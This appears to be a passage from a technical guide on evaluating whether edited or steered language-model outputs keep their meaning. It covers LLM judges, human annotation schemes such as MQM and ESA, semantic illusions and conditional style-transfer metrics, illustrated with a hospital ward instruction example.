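A fixed threshold on whole documents is unsafe because the score for the same error depends on the judge and the length of the text. With a threshold of 90, GPT-4o would flag 84% of the long documents with a negated sentence, and GPT-5.6 Sol would flag 1%. A hospital that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol and kept the same threshold would miss nearly all such errors in long documents.

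Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. When Aksoy and colleagues scored identical pairs of single sentences twice, the two scores differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average, depending on the judge. A threshold of 98 would therefore probably flag many sound documents by chance.

Comparing shorter pieces stops the unchanged text from diluting the error:

1. The tester or a program matches each sentence of the output with the sentence or sentences of the source that cover the same content.
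2. The judge compares each matched pair, with the neighbouring sentences available to show what words like "it" refer to.
3. Any sentence without a match counts as a possible omission or addition.
4. The lowest score decides the verdict, not the average.

The last step matters a lot because if 18 pairs score 100 and one negated pair scores 52, the average is 97.5 but the lowest score is 52.

Comparing sentence by sentence produces more false alarms, because a sound document has to pass many comparisons. If the judge correctly passes 98% of sound sentence pairs and its mistakes are independent, a sound document of 19 sentences passes about 68% of the time (0.98¹⁹). This method can also miss a conflict between a sentence and another part of the document, so a second comparison of the whole text is still useful.

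### How many small changes judges catch

Klein's study gives more direct evidence of the judges' accuracy. He needed pairs of product reviews and biographies in which an edit had changed one property, such as the use of negation, without changing the opinion or occupation. To test his two judges, he took edits that both had accepted and added an error to each, with 50 examples of each type of error for each kind of edit. The table shows how many of these altered edits the judges still accepted. The first judge was one of two Qwen models, depending on the texts.

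| Planted change | Qwen accepts | gpt-oss-120b accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88–98% | 92–98% | 86–94% |
| Opinion reversed | 8–16% | 12–14% | 6–8% |
| Opinion clearly stronger or weaker | 18% | 58–68% | 16–18% |
| Minor fact changed | 76–96% | 52–90% | 52–88% |

The judges caught most reversals, the errors closest to V4. But gpt-oss-120b missed more than half of the changes in strength, which are closer to V2, even though Klein explicitly asked about strength in the prompt. The high figures for minor facts partly reflect his rule that judges should reject only major changes of meaning outside the properties he asked about. A ward's prompt would have to define any changed number as major, or V3 might pass as a minor change.

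gpt-oss-120b had looked excellent in a different test. When it had to decide whether two restaurant reviews expressed the same sentiment about the food or the service, it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of pairs, about as often as a single annotator agreed with the others. Good agreement on one question evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice a different kind of change.

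A judge can also have high agreement with humans because errors are rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) had models check pairs of sentences in a grammar test. Human judges found 5.5% of the pairs faulty. The models that had to choose the better sentence agreed with the human majority on about 94–95% of pairs but found only 9–20% of the faulty ones. A judge that passed every pair would have agreed 94.5% of the time. The test covered grammar, not meaning, but a judge of meaning could also have high agreement while missing most errors if those errors are rare.

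When a judge model flags few alterations, that is weak evidence that the rest preserved meaning. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-5 checked 2,400 altered test questions and flagged only five as having lost crucial information. Nearly all the alterations may have been harmless, or GPT-5 may have missed most of the harmful ones. We can't tell which from the count alone, and correcting it requires knowing the judge's error rates.

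Models may still mishandle negation when they have to reason about it instead of comparing two sentences. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and negated them. The models changed their answers in only 29–63% of cases. A judge that sees both versions has an easier task, but one that answers questions about each text separately could make this mistake.

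The strongest models of late 2026 may catch more errors than the judges in these tests. Klein had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 read 100 edited reviews that both of his judges had accepted. The two models marked as wrong 12–22% of the edits that added or removed a negation. But they gave the same label to only 73 of the 100 reviews, so a stronger judge doesn't remove the need for a test.

### When the judge resembles the edited model

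Using the edited model, or a closely related model, as the judge is convenient but risky. The judge may rate text that resembles its own more highly, and it may miss the same errors that the edited model does. If a model treats "should" as an acceptable polite form of "must" when writing, a related model may do the same when judging.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured judges' preference for answers from their own model family, using four older open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family judged answers from all four, but no model judged its own output. They compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, since a Qwen judge might prefer Qwen answers because they really are better. Qwen answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage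 points. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Judges may favour related models partly because their text is more familiar. Judges gave each token of a related model's text about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Newer models may share this bias, since *CAREBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient towards their own families when judging the safety of answers.

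These studies concern which answer is better or acceptable, so the size of the effect on judgements of meaning is unknown. Its direction is also uncertain, because an edit may make the output less typical of the model, and a related judge that favours familiar text might then rate the edited output more harshly than the unedited one.

Language-model judges tend to track meaning better than similarity metrics do when style changes, but the change in tone from a politeness edit can also affect their scores. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the tone, length or stated source of answers without changing their content, and found that seven judges' scores shifted. They could also reproduce the shifts by adding a steering vector to the judge's activations, so if the edited model is also the judge, the tester should at least switch the edit off before judging.

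### Checking the judge

A second judge is most useful if it comes from a different model family. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B answered factual questions with misleading cues. When the cue was a false appeal to authority, a second model from the same family raised accuracy only from 0.665 to 0.740. A model from another family did better on three of the four kinds of cue, although the best choice of second model depended on the cue. Faghih and colleagues used different models to write and judge their rewordings, but all came from OpenAI, so the models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

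Requiring both judges to pass a text makes the check stricter. On Klein's restaurant reviews, which people had labelled for sentiment, the two judges together rejected 84% of the failed edits but also half of the sound ones, partly for poor fluency. Anyone reviewing the rejected texts would therefore have to read many sound ones.

Swapping the order of the two texts tests whether the verdict depends on their position. Awuni and colleagues found that 55.4% of swaps reversed the judge's choice of the better answer. Klein's judges were much steadier on his task, and in a new order they again accepted 86–94% of the edits they had accepted before. A meaning check allows a more specific test, because a judge that reports the call to the doctor in V6 as an addition should report it as an omission after the swap. If the verdicts conflict, the tester can send the pair to a person. Swapping can't reveal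 a family preference, since the judge may favour the same text in both positions.

Planted errors are the most informative check because the tester knows the right answer. For the politeness edit, the tester takes several dozen polite rewrites that people have approved and makes a damaged copy of each, with a weakened obligation, a changed number, a reversed action, a missing condition or an added duty. The test also includes the approved rewrites, to measure specificity. Someone other than the judge should write the errors. In Klein's study, gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the errors and then judged them, which may have contributed to its leniency.

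A judge's results should be reported separately for each type of error. A judge that catches 45 of 50 reversed actions but only 15 of 50 weakened obligations has an overall sensitivity of 0.60. Its sensitivity is only 0.30 for weakened obligations, the error that a politeness edit is most likely to cause.

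## Human ratings and error marking

Researchers usually test an automatic check by comparing its results with human judgments, so human mistakes carry over into the test. Hospitals and publishers also have people check texts directly when the texts are important enough. The reliability of human judgments depends on the task given to the annotators, the people who rate or label the texts.

### Scales and yes-or-no questions

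The simplest procedure is to show annotators both texts and ask for a rating, perhaps from 1 to 7 or from 0 to 100. Machine translation researchers have long used such scales. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) recounts that WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems, began in 2006 with two scores, adequacy for how much of the source's meaning a translation preserved and fluency for how well it read. In 2017 the organisers adopted direct assessment, a single score from 0 to 100.

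A single score is quick to give but hard to interpret. An annotator who gives V3 90 points may have overlooked the 80, or may think one wrong number matters little in an otherwise correct sentence. Kocmi and colleagues also cite evidence that direct assessment favours fluency over adequacy, and V2 to V6 are all fluent.

Describing the levels of a rating scale helps only if the descriptions cover the errors being rated. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses a scale on which scores from 67 to 94 are for translations that keep the core meaning but may leave out some insignificant parts. V5 leaves out "below 90", and raters can't tell from the scale whether that part is insignificant.

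A yes-or-no question needs no threshold. For the ward instruction, it could be: "Could the hospital replace the first text with the second without changing what any nurse must or may do?" The right answer is yes for V1 and no for the other five. If the question is only whether the texts are interchangeable, annotators have to guess the purpose.

Annotators can also choose which of two outputs is closer to the source. Kocmi and colleagues report that choosing the better translation took less effort than scoring adequacy and fluency, and that annotators agreed with each other more. This method suits comparisons of edited and unedited outputs, but the chosen output may still distort the source's meaning.

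### Marking errors by type and severity

The most detailed common procedure is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which annotators list errors instead of giving a score. In the version that Almaghout and colleagues use, an annotator does three things for each error:

1. Highlight the faulty words, called the error span.
2. Choose a category, such as mistranslation, addition, omission or awkward style.
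3. Choose a severity. A major error changes the meaning significantly and may mislead the reader. A minor one is noticeable but doesn't mislead.

A formula turns the list into a score:

score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

Applied to the ward instruction, with the source sentence in place of a text in another language, MQM gives these results:

| Output | Error span | Category | Severity | Score |
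|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | "should" | mistranslation | major | −5 |
| V3 | "80" | mistranslation | major | −5 |
| V4 | "continue" | mistranslation | major | −5 |
| V5 | "below 90" (in the source) | omission | major | −5 |
| V6 | "and call the doctor" | addition | major | −5 |

Annotators may disagree about the severity of V2. One who reads "should" as a polite "must" might call the error minor, for a score of −1. V1 would get the same score if the annotator marked "Kindly note" as awkward. Instructions for checking a politeness edit should therefore define any change of obligation as major and exclude changes of tone, since the edit is meant to change tone. They could also give obligation its own category, because MQM puts V2, V3 and V4 under the same heading.

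The total error score can also mislead, because five awkward phrases count as much as one reversed action and longer texts contain more errors. Someone checking an edit will learn more from the list of errors than from the total.

The list can also include the results of automatic checks. W3C's *MQM Terminology* uses "issue" for a possible error, typically found by software, that no human evaluator has examined yet. A flag from an NLI model or an LLM judge is an issue in this sense, and becomes an error only if a person confirms it.

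Error Span Annotation (ESA), which Kocmi and colleagues introduced, is cheaper than MQM and doesn't require specially trained experts. Annotators mark the span and severity of each error but not its category, and use a special tag for omissions. They then score the whole passage from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. The median time per paragraph was 29 seconds, compared with 38 for MQM.

### How well annotators agree

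Kocmi and colleagues hired MQM professionals to annotate English–German translations that another group had already annotated for WMT. The new group marked an average of 0.53 errors per passage, while the earlier group had marked 3.37. A third of the errors were major in both groups, so the groups differed on major errors as well as minor ones. When the new annotators repeated the task two months later, they marked words that overlapped with their first annotations in only 29% of cases, and gave them the same severity in 17%.

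The researchers also planted errors by replacing part of a translation with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." MQM annotators marked 76% of these and ESA annotators 56%. The damaged version got a lower score than the original in 86% of cases, so some ESA annotators evidently noticed a fault without marking it. Random words are much easier to notice than "should" in place of "must", so annotators probably miss more of the small changes in meaning.

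Almaghout and colleagues had the same translations annotated twice, by different professionals, in 70 language pairs. They measured agreement with F1, which is 0.5 if two annotators mark ten errors each and five of the errors overlap. They also analysed public WMT data.

| Agreement between people (F1) | WMT data | 70 language pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.20 |
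| Mistranslations | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Omissions | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Additions | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Passages without errors | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Agreement on the overall scores was also low. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Many researchers require at least 0.667 before drawing tentative conclusions, and nearly all language pairs scored below that.

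These texts were often well over a hundred words long, and the annotators had to work in two languages. Comparing two short English instructions should be easier. Still, one annotator's verdict of "no errors" is weak evidence, since annotators rarely agreed on which long passages were free of errors.

### What a second reading finds

Annotators disagree partly because they overlook errors. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional translators a finished MQM annotation and let them delete, change or add error marks. Some received their own earlier annotation and others a colleague's, without knowing whose it was. The table shows the changes for two language pairs, as percentages of the errors marked in the first annotation.

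| Change | Own work | Colleague's work |
|---|---|---|
| Errors deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% |
| Errors changed | 6–8% | 12–13% |
| Errors added | 30–41% | 55–59% |

The second reading also brought separate groups of annotators closer together, which suggests that translators didn't add these errors merely because the task invited them to. For English–German, two single readings agreed 57% of the time on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal. After a second reading on both sides, agreement rose to 66%. Random additions wouldn't have raised it.

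Second readers can also trust the first annotation too much. Riley and colleagues added false error marks to words that none of the three original annotators had marked. The second readers kept 13% of these marks in one language pair and 25% in the other, and one person kept 79%. A second reader should therefore read the text without the marks first, even though this takes longer.

If two readers each miss 40% of damaged texts, and their misses are independent, together they miss 16%. In practice they will miss more, because an error that one reader overlooks is often hard for the next to see.

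### People compared with models

Almaghout and colleagues also gave the MQM task to four language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores agreed with human scores significantly better than human scores agreed with each other in 25 of the 70 language pairs, and significantly worse in 7. The researchers warn against concluding that the model is more reliable than a careful person, because the human agreement was so weak.

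For English–Hindi and English–Thai, the two human annotations agreed about as well as chance or worse, while Gemini agreed much better with one of them than with the other. This suggests that one human annotation was faulty. A model can therefore help find faulty human annotations, provided a person then examines the disputed texts.

Models used as raters can also fail to apply a rule that human raters follow. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The instructions required a score of zero for the wrong variant, and the human raters consistently gave it. The models' prompt contained the same rule, but the models gave these translations high scores because they were otherwise accurate.

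Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, compared how models and professional translators marked errors on 225 test questions in nine languages. GPT-5.2, the best model, found 44% of the error spans that the professionals marked. Only one professional worked on each language, so some of the spans it missed may have been matters of taste, but the researchers' own inspection showed that GPT-5.2 sometimes missed subtle differences in meaning.

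Their examples show that a small change can alter the meaning. A Danish translation turned a shorter stopping distance into a shorter stopping time, and a Slovenian one turned feet into metres, which made the calculation wrong. Stronger models have appeared since these experiments, so the figures probably understate what the best models can now find.

### Semantic illusions

Even careful readers can miss small changes. In a semantic illusion, a reader overlooks a wrong word because it fits the rest of the text. The classic example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

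*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted, but people who knew the facts still answered as if the question were correct (for example, "two") 52.3% of the time. In a second experiment, participants judged whether statements were true or false, and the wrong name came at the beginning, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark". The error rate fell to 26.5%.

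One explanation, according to *Is less readable liked better?*, is that Moses and Noah are so closely associated that the wrong name doesn't stand out. In one study, a harder-to-read font helped people notice the error, perhaps because it made them read more carefully, but other studies found the opposite. *Focus, Newness and Their Combination* reports that readers are more likely to detect a change in the part of a sentence that carries its main point.

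Readers can even reverse a sentence's meaning to make it plausible. Most people take "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" to mean that doctors should treat every head injury. Literally, it means that doctors should ignore every head injury, just as "No missile is too small to be banned" means that every missile should be banned.

The error in V2 is hard to see because "should" is closely related to "must" and most readers will probably concentrate on the action and the pressure. However, annotators with the source beside them have a better chance of noticing it than the participants in the Moses experiments, who saw only the distorted sentence.

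Aksoy and colleagues mention semantic illusions as a reason to doubt that people reliably notice small differences between near-identical documents. In a contract, for example, replacing "and" with "or" can change what the parties owe each other.

Erickson and Mattson's second experiment suggests that directing annotators' attention to the words that matter would help. Annotators could answer a separate comprehension question about whether each text requires the action. A program could also highlight every word that differs, which would expose the changes in V2 to V6 but highlight most of the sentence in V1.

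### Readable texts and missing content

People may not use the source text even when it is on the screen. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people English texts next to versions that had been prepared in advance but were presented as the output of a system that translated the texts into Chinese and back. ChatGPT-4 had written an easy-to-read version of each text, and a researcher had then restored some of the lost content to make a more faithful version. Each participant rated the overall quality of only one kind of version, on a scale from 1 to 7.

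| Source text | Readable version | Faithful version |
|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 5.27 | 5.85 |
| Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* | 5.21 | 5.23 |

For the simple stories, people preferred the faithful version. For the *Meditations*, they rated both versions almost the same, although the readable one shared only 14% of its content words with the source, compared with 45% for the faithful one. (These figures are Jaccard overlaps, the measure of shared wording from the section on embeddings.)

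People may have found the difficult source too much work to compare, or they may have noticed the losses but cared more about ease of reading. A single question about quality can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also used only two texts of each kind, and the researchers collected ratings for the two versions at different times. Its result is still a good reason to ask about preserved content and ease of reading separately, especially when the source is hard to read.

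Some evaluations compare a translation only with a trusted reference translation, not with the source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, argue that this can't establish adequacy, because adequacy is a relation between a translation and its source. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The proposal could be either man's. If the reference makes it Mohan's, a translation that keeps the ambiguity will look wrong, and one that makes the same unsupported choice will look right.

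The same thing can happen in a rewrite. In the ward instruction, "the pressure" could refer to more than one reading. If the edited and unedited outputs both have "the systolic pressure", comparing them will show no difference, even though both are more specific than the source.

Supplying the source isn't enough if the evaluator gives it little weight. Gain and colleagues took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. Scores from COMET, a trained metric that takes both as input, fell more than ten times as much with a wrong reference as with a wrong source. COMET was evidently measuring mainly agreement with the reference.

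A reference can still help an annotator understand a difficult source. The argument is that annotators should follow the source when the two conflict. Open generation has no source, so annotators can't judge adequacy in this sense.

### Disagreement that isn't error

Even annotators who read carefully and see every difference may disagree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this for entailment in 2019, according to Choi (2026) in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* They found that disagreement persisted as they added annotators, and that random noise around one true label couldn't explain it.

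ChaosNLI is a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair of sentences. For the premise "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful", 25 people chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. Some readers presumably took "can be" to imply "but aren't always".

ChaosNLI includes only pairs on which five earlier raters had split three to two, so it overstates how common such splits are. Choi tested whether logical words such as "not", "most" and "only" predict these splits, and found that they explain only a few percent of the variation, so a tester can't identify the disputed pairs by looking for difficult logic.

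Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five people label each of 225 pairs that an older dataset had labeled "neutral", and explain their choices. All five agreed on 105 pairs, split four to one on 68 and three to two on 39, and split in other ways on the remaining 13. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 5.39 for the unanimous pairs and 4.67 for those that split three to two. People on both sides of a split were therefore fairly sure of their answers, so asking annotators to flag the cases they doubt would miss many disputes.

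*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes such variation from annotation errors, which result from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or technical problems. In two datasets of people's preferences between model answers, annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and error alone accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Judgements of meaning are less subjective than preferences, so error probably accounts for a larger share of disagreements about meaning.

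Statistics can help locate the source of a disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the difficulty of an item, the overall strictness of each annotator, and the interaction between annotators and items. Suppose one nurse objects to every softened obligation but ignores missing details, while another does the reverse. Their disagreement comes from the interaction, not from carelessness or a difference in overall strictness. When such patterns are strong, a single correct label is harder to defend.

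A simpler method is to ask the raters again. The VariErr dataset, which Choi also uses, includes a second round of this kind to separate mistaken labels from genuine variation. For V2, the tester could point out the change from "must" to "should" to everyone who passed the text. Any who now reject it had overlooked the word, while the rest interpret it differently.

### One label or the whole distribution

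The case for a single reference label is partly practical. A hospital has to decide whether to send a text, and calculating sensitivity and specificity requires labeling each pair as either sound or damaged. The hospital may also have a rule that "must" marks duties and "should" marks recommendations. Under that rule, an annotator who marks V2 as sound is wrong, even if every colleague agrees.

A majority vote without such a rule can hide the most important finding. Suppose 60% of nurses read "should" in a protocol as an order and 40% read it as advice. The majority label for V2 is "sound", even though 40% of the nurses believe they are allowed to leave the infusion running at a pressure of 85. Keeping the distribution, meaning the share of annotators who chose each answer, preserves this disagreement.

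Majority labels on disputed pairs are also unstable. With this 60–40 split, a random panel of five nurses would pass V2 68% of the time and flag it the other 32%. Two such panels would reach opposite verdicts in 43% of cases, so an automatic check could look right or wrong depending on which panel a researcher recruited.

Single labels have another weakness as a standard, because they can penalize a check for catching damage that the annotators missed. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs are damaged, and annotators notice only 12 of them. A check flags 18 of the 20, including 11 of the 12 the annotators noticed, and no sound pairs. Its true specificity is 1.00. Measured against the human labels, the other seven correct flags count as false alarms, and specificity drops to 81/88, or 0.92. A researcher should therefore have someone reread the pairs on which the check and the annotators disagree, and include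 planted errors, whose correct labels don't depend on anyone noticing them.

If researchers keep the distribution, they can test whether a check's scores match it. For V2, a check that gives a 40% probability of damage would match the nurses better than one that gives 5%. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, proposes reporting results separately for items people agree on and items they don't. Failures on the items people agree on are clearer evidence against a check.

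The hospital can keep the distribution and still make a decision. For example, it could ask ten nurses and flag any text that at least two of them read as changing what they must do. With the 60–40 split, this method would flag V2 about 95% of the time. If each nurse wrongly objects to a sound text 5% of the time, independently of the others, it would also flag about 9% of sound texts. Checking those texts again is a small amount of extra work compared with the problem of having some of a ward's staff think a rule is optional.

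## Separating the requested change from damage

Most of the checks so far test for any difference between two texts, but a successful edit always changes the text. Suppose a researcher compares edited with unedited outputs at several steering strengths and keeps the strength with the highest similarity score. If the model always picks the most probable token, the outputs are identical at zero strength (α = 0), so the researcher will choose an edit that does nothing. As the strength rises and the tone changes, the score tends to fall even if the content stays the same.

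Human ratings of overall similarity have the same problem. *C-STS* (2023), which introduces a dataset for judging similarity in one named respect at a time, treats an ordinary rating as a weighted sum:

similarity = Σ wᵢ simᵢ, with Σ wᵢ = 1

Here simᵢ is how similar the texts are in one respect, such as tone, and wᵢ is the weight a rater gives that respect. Raters don't state their weights, and each may use different ones. In the table, both raters see the same differences from the ward instruction. Rater A gives tone a weight of 0.4 and the other respects 0.2 each, while rater B gives tone 0.1 and the others 0.3 each.

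| Output | Tone | Obligation | Number | Action | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| V1, faithful and polite | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| V2, "should" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Rater A prefers V2 to V1, rater B prefers V1 to V2, and both prefer the copy. If they leave tone out of their weighted scores, V1 ties with the copy and V2 scores lower, no matter how they weight the other criteria. Judging content while setting aside the requested change is called conditional evaluation.

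### Large changes of style with planted errors

Pauli and colleagues tested whether common metrics can exclude the requested change from their scores. They compared eight scoring methods with human ratings of content, first on existing datasets of rewrites that changed sentiment, formality, reading level, technical level or the appropriateness of an argument. The rewrites came from both automatic systems and people.

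The researchers then built a test set of 500 rewrites, two for each source sentence. One rewrite changes the style a lot and keeps the content. The other changes the style less and stays close to the source's wording, but has a planted error that replaces, omits or invents a key detail. GPT-4o-mini generated 400 rewrites, making headlines catchier, emails more polite, requests more persuasive and informal sentences formal. The researchers wrote the other 100, changing the sentiment of news headlines or removing toxic language.

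Three people rated each rewrite from 1 to 5, once for the style change and once for the content unrelated to it. They agreed well on content, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.768. Agreement was lowest for the politeness rewrites, at 0.645.

The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with the human ratings of content. The first two columns of figures are averages over the existing datasets.

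| Method | System outputs | Rewrites by people | New test set | Politeness part of new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Embedding cosine | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

BERTScore was the best method on system outputs but nearly useless on the new set, where the cosine similarity of embeddings had no measurable relation to the human ratings. Llama, which had ranked behind BERTScore and BLEURT on system outputs, was far ahead on the new set.

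QuestEval, which compares answers to questions, had the lowest correlation on system outputs but beat BERTScore and cosine similarity on the new set. This makes sense, because changing only the tone leaves most answers unchanged. Still, a correlation of 0.21 is too low for checking single texts, and the 0.19 for politeness could be due to chance. QuestEval was better at comparing whole systems. On a formality dataset, its scores for single rewrites had a correlation of only 0.25 with human ratings, but it ranked the systems almost exactly as people did (Kendall's τ of 0.93, where 1 is an identical ranking).

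### Why the older datasets hid the fault

Pauli and colleagues suggest that the successful outputs in the older datasets happened to resemble their sources, while the failures didn't. If the good rewrites are near copies and the bad ones are garbled, counting shared words is enough to tell them apart. The human rewrites had a different limitation, since they probably contained few serious errors to detect.

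The ratings are consistent with this explanation. Five of the datasets had human ratings for both style and content, and in four of them the two ratings were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.10 to 0.71. A metric could therefore do well on those four without separating style from content.

The new test set is biased in the opposite direction. Its faithful rewrites change the wording most and its damaged ones change it least, so any measure of shared wording is bound to do badly. Frias's first test of encoders had the same bias. Real edited outputs will be more mixed, so the correlation of 0.01 doesn't predict how cosine similarity would do on them, but it does show that the earlier 0.62 depended on the choice of texts.

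The comparison with Llama is also less clean than it looks. Llama is much larger than the encoders behind BERTScore and the cosine score, and its prompt also named the requested style. The first version of the study, from February 2025, has no run in which Llama judged the same rewrites without knowing the style, so some of its lead may come from size alone. (That version's appendix also gives the name of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model where the main text says 70B, which is probably a slip.)

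Newer models have replaced all of those tested. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of programs that detect machine-written Russian, cites the finding about similarity metrics as current but didn't repeat the experiment. A repeat should include weakened obligations, which were not among the types of error planted in the original. Klein's results suggest that newer judges may still miss many such changes.

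### Masking the style words

An older remedy is to hide the words that carry the style. Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, did this for restaurant and business reviews whose sentiment a model had reversed:

1. Train a simple classifier to tell positive from negative reviews.
2. List the words with the largest weights in the classifier, such as "horrible" and "marvelous".
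3. Replace those words with a placeholder in both texts.
4. Compare what is left.

Masking the style words turns both "The soup was horrible" and "The soup was marvelous" into "The soup was [style]", so the requested change no longer lowers the score. Masking also helped human raters, who no longer had to decide which words to ignore. Their agreement on content rose from 0.173 to 0.297 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though 0.297 is still low.

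The method assumes that each word is either style or content. In one example from the study, the list of style words included both "n't" and "recommend", so the mask covered the negation in a review that didn't recommend the place. This is acceptable in a test of sentiment edits, because those edits are meant to reverse the recommendation.

This would be a serious fault in a test of politeness edits. A classifier trained on polite and impolite requests may well give large weights to "must" and "should". With those words masked, the source and V2 would both read "The nurse [style] stop the infusion if the pressure falls below 90", and they would match perfectly in any comparison. Mir and colleagues kept their list short to avoid masking content, and expected more difficulty with styles such as formality, where style words and content words are harder to separate.

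### Telling the judge what may change

A prompt can specify what the requested change should leave intact. Pauli and colleagues gave Llama the source, the rewrite and the requested style, and asked it to rate meaning and style separately. Their prompt said that content unrelated to the style should ideally stay the same. Tran and colleagues also separated the two questions in a survey of human annotators, who chose which of two rewrites better matched an author's writing, then which better preserved the source's meaning. They could answer "tie" or "neither" to either question. But the second question didn't specify which differences belonged to the author's style, so the annotators had to decide.

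Naming a condition doesn't help much if the condition is vague. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) re-annotated part of the C-STS dataset and found discrepancies in 55% of the cases. They traced these to mistakes in the original labels, badly defined conditions and an unclear description of the task. As a remedy, they treated the condition as a question and had a model answer it. On the ward, "similar in obligation" is vague, but "Does the text require the nurse to stop the infusion, or only recommend it?" has a definite answer for each text.

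Telling a judge what the edit was for is also risky, because the judge may excuse damage as part of the request. Klein hid the purpose of his edits from his judges for a related reason. A tester can instead list what has to stay the same without saying which property the edit targeted. Testing a judge on the same planted errors with both kinds of prompt would show whether the difference matters for that judge.

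An exact copy of the source passes every check on content, so the requested change needs its own score. In the human evaluation in *HyperStyler* (2026), which tested systems that imitate an author's style, ParaGuide had the highest content score of the seven versions compared (1.20) and the lowest style score (0.44). HyperStyler itself scored 1.15 for content, which was not significantly lower, and 0.61 for style. Ranking by content alone would have favoured the system that was rated worst at imitating style. The study also reports the geometric mean of the two scores, which is zero if either is zero, so a system that copied the source and never achieved the style would score zero overall.

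The opposite omission is more dangerous. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) had people rate how strongly the text showed the steered quality and how comprehensible it was. V4 would not stand out on either rating, since it is perfectly comprehensible.

### Scoring each word by the instruction that explains it

Pauli and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs only a small language model. It runs through the rewrite token by token and computes each token's probability after three different instructions: rewrite the source in the requested style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The score is

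C = (1/n) Σ log max(pᵢˢ, pᵢᵖ, pᵢʳ)

where n is the number of tokens in the rewrite, and pᵢˢ, pᵢᵖ and pᵢʳ are the probabilities of token i under the style, paraphrase and repeat instructions. Only the largest of the three counts, because a token is acceptable if any of the instructions explains it. A token that is improbable under all three suggests an error and lowers the score.

This example uses invented probabilities and counts each word as one token. Every word repeated from the source has a probability of 0.9. "80" gets 0.001 because it is unlikely under any instruction, while "should" gets 0.3 because it is a natural choice when the model has to be more polite. The 17 words of V1 get 0.5 each.

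| Output | C |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the source | −0.11 |
| V2, "should" | −0.20 |
| V3, 80 | −0.67 |
| V1, faithful and polite | −0.69 |

The wrong number in V3 lowers the score sharply, as it should. V2 scores close to the copy because the measure gives high scores to whatever a model is likely to write when asked for politeness, and that includes weaker obligations. V1 ranks last because the probability is split among many good polite wordings. Omissions are also hard to detect, since a missing phrase has no tokens to score. In V5, the only sign of the missing "below 90" is an unexpected full stop after "falls".

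On the new test set, the version with an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, and 0.64 on the politeness part. That is well above the similarity metrics and well below the prompted Llama. On the sentiment part, the correlation was 0.09, no better than chance. *Mind the Style Gap* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that the measure agreed with people better than a prompted judge of similar size did, so the measure may suit a tester who can't run a large model.

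### When the requested change is part of the meaning

All these remedies rely on the requested change being separate from the content. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* describes content as what a writer conveys and style as how the writer conveys it. By that description, adding "kindly" to an instruction changes its style, but reversing the opinion in a review changes its content.

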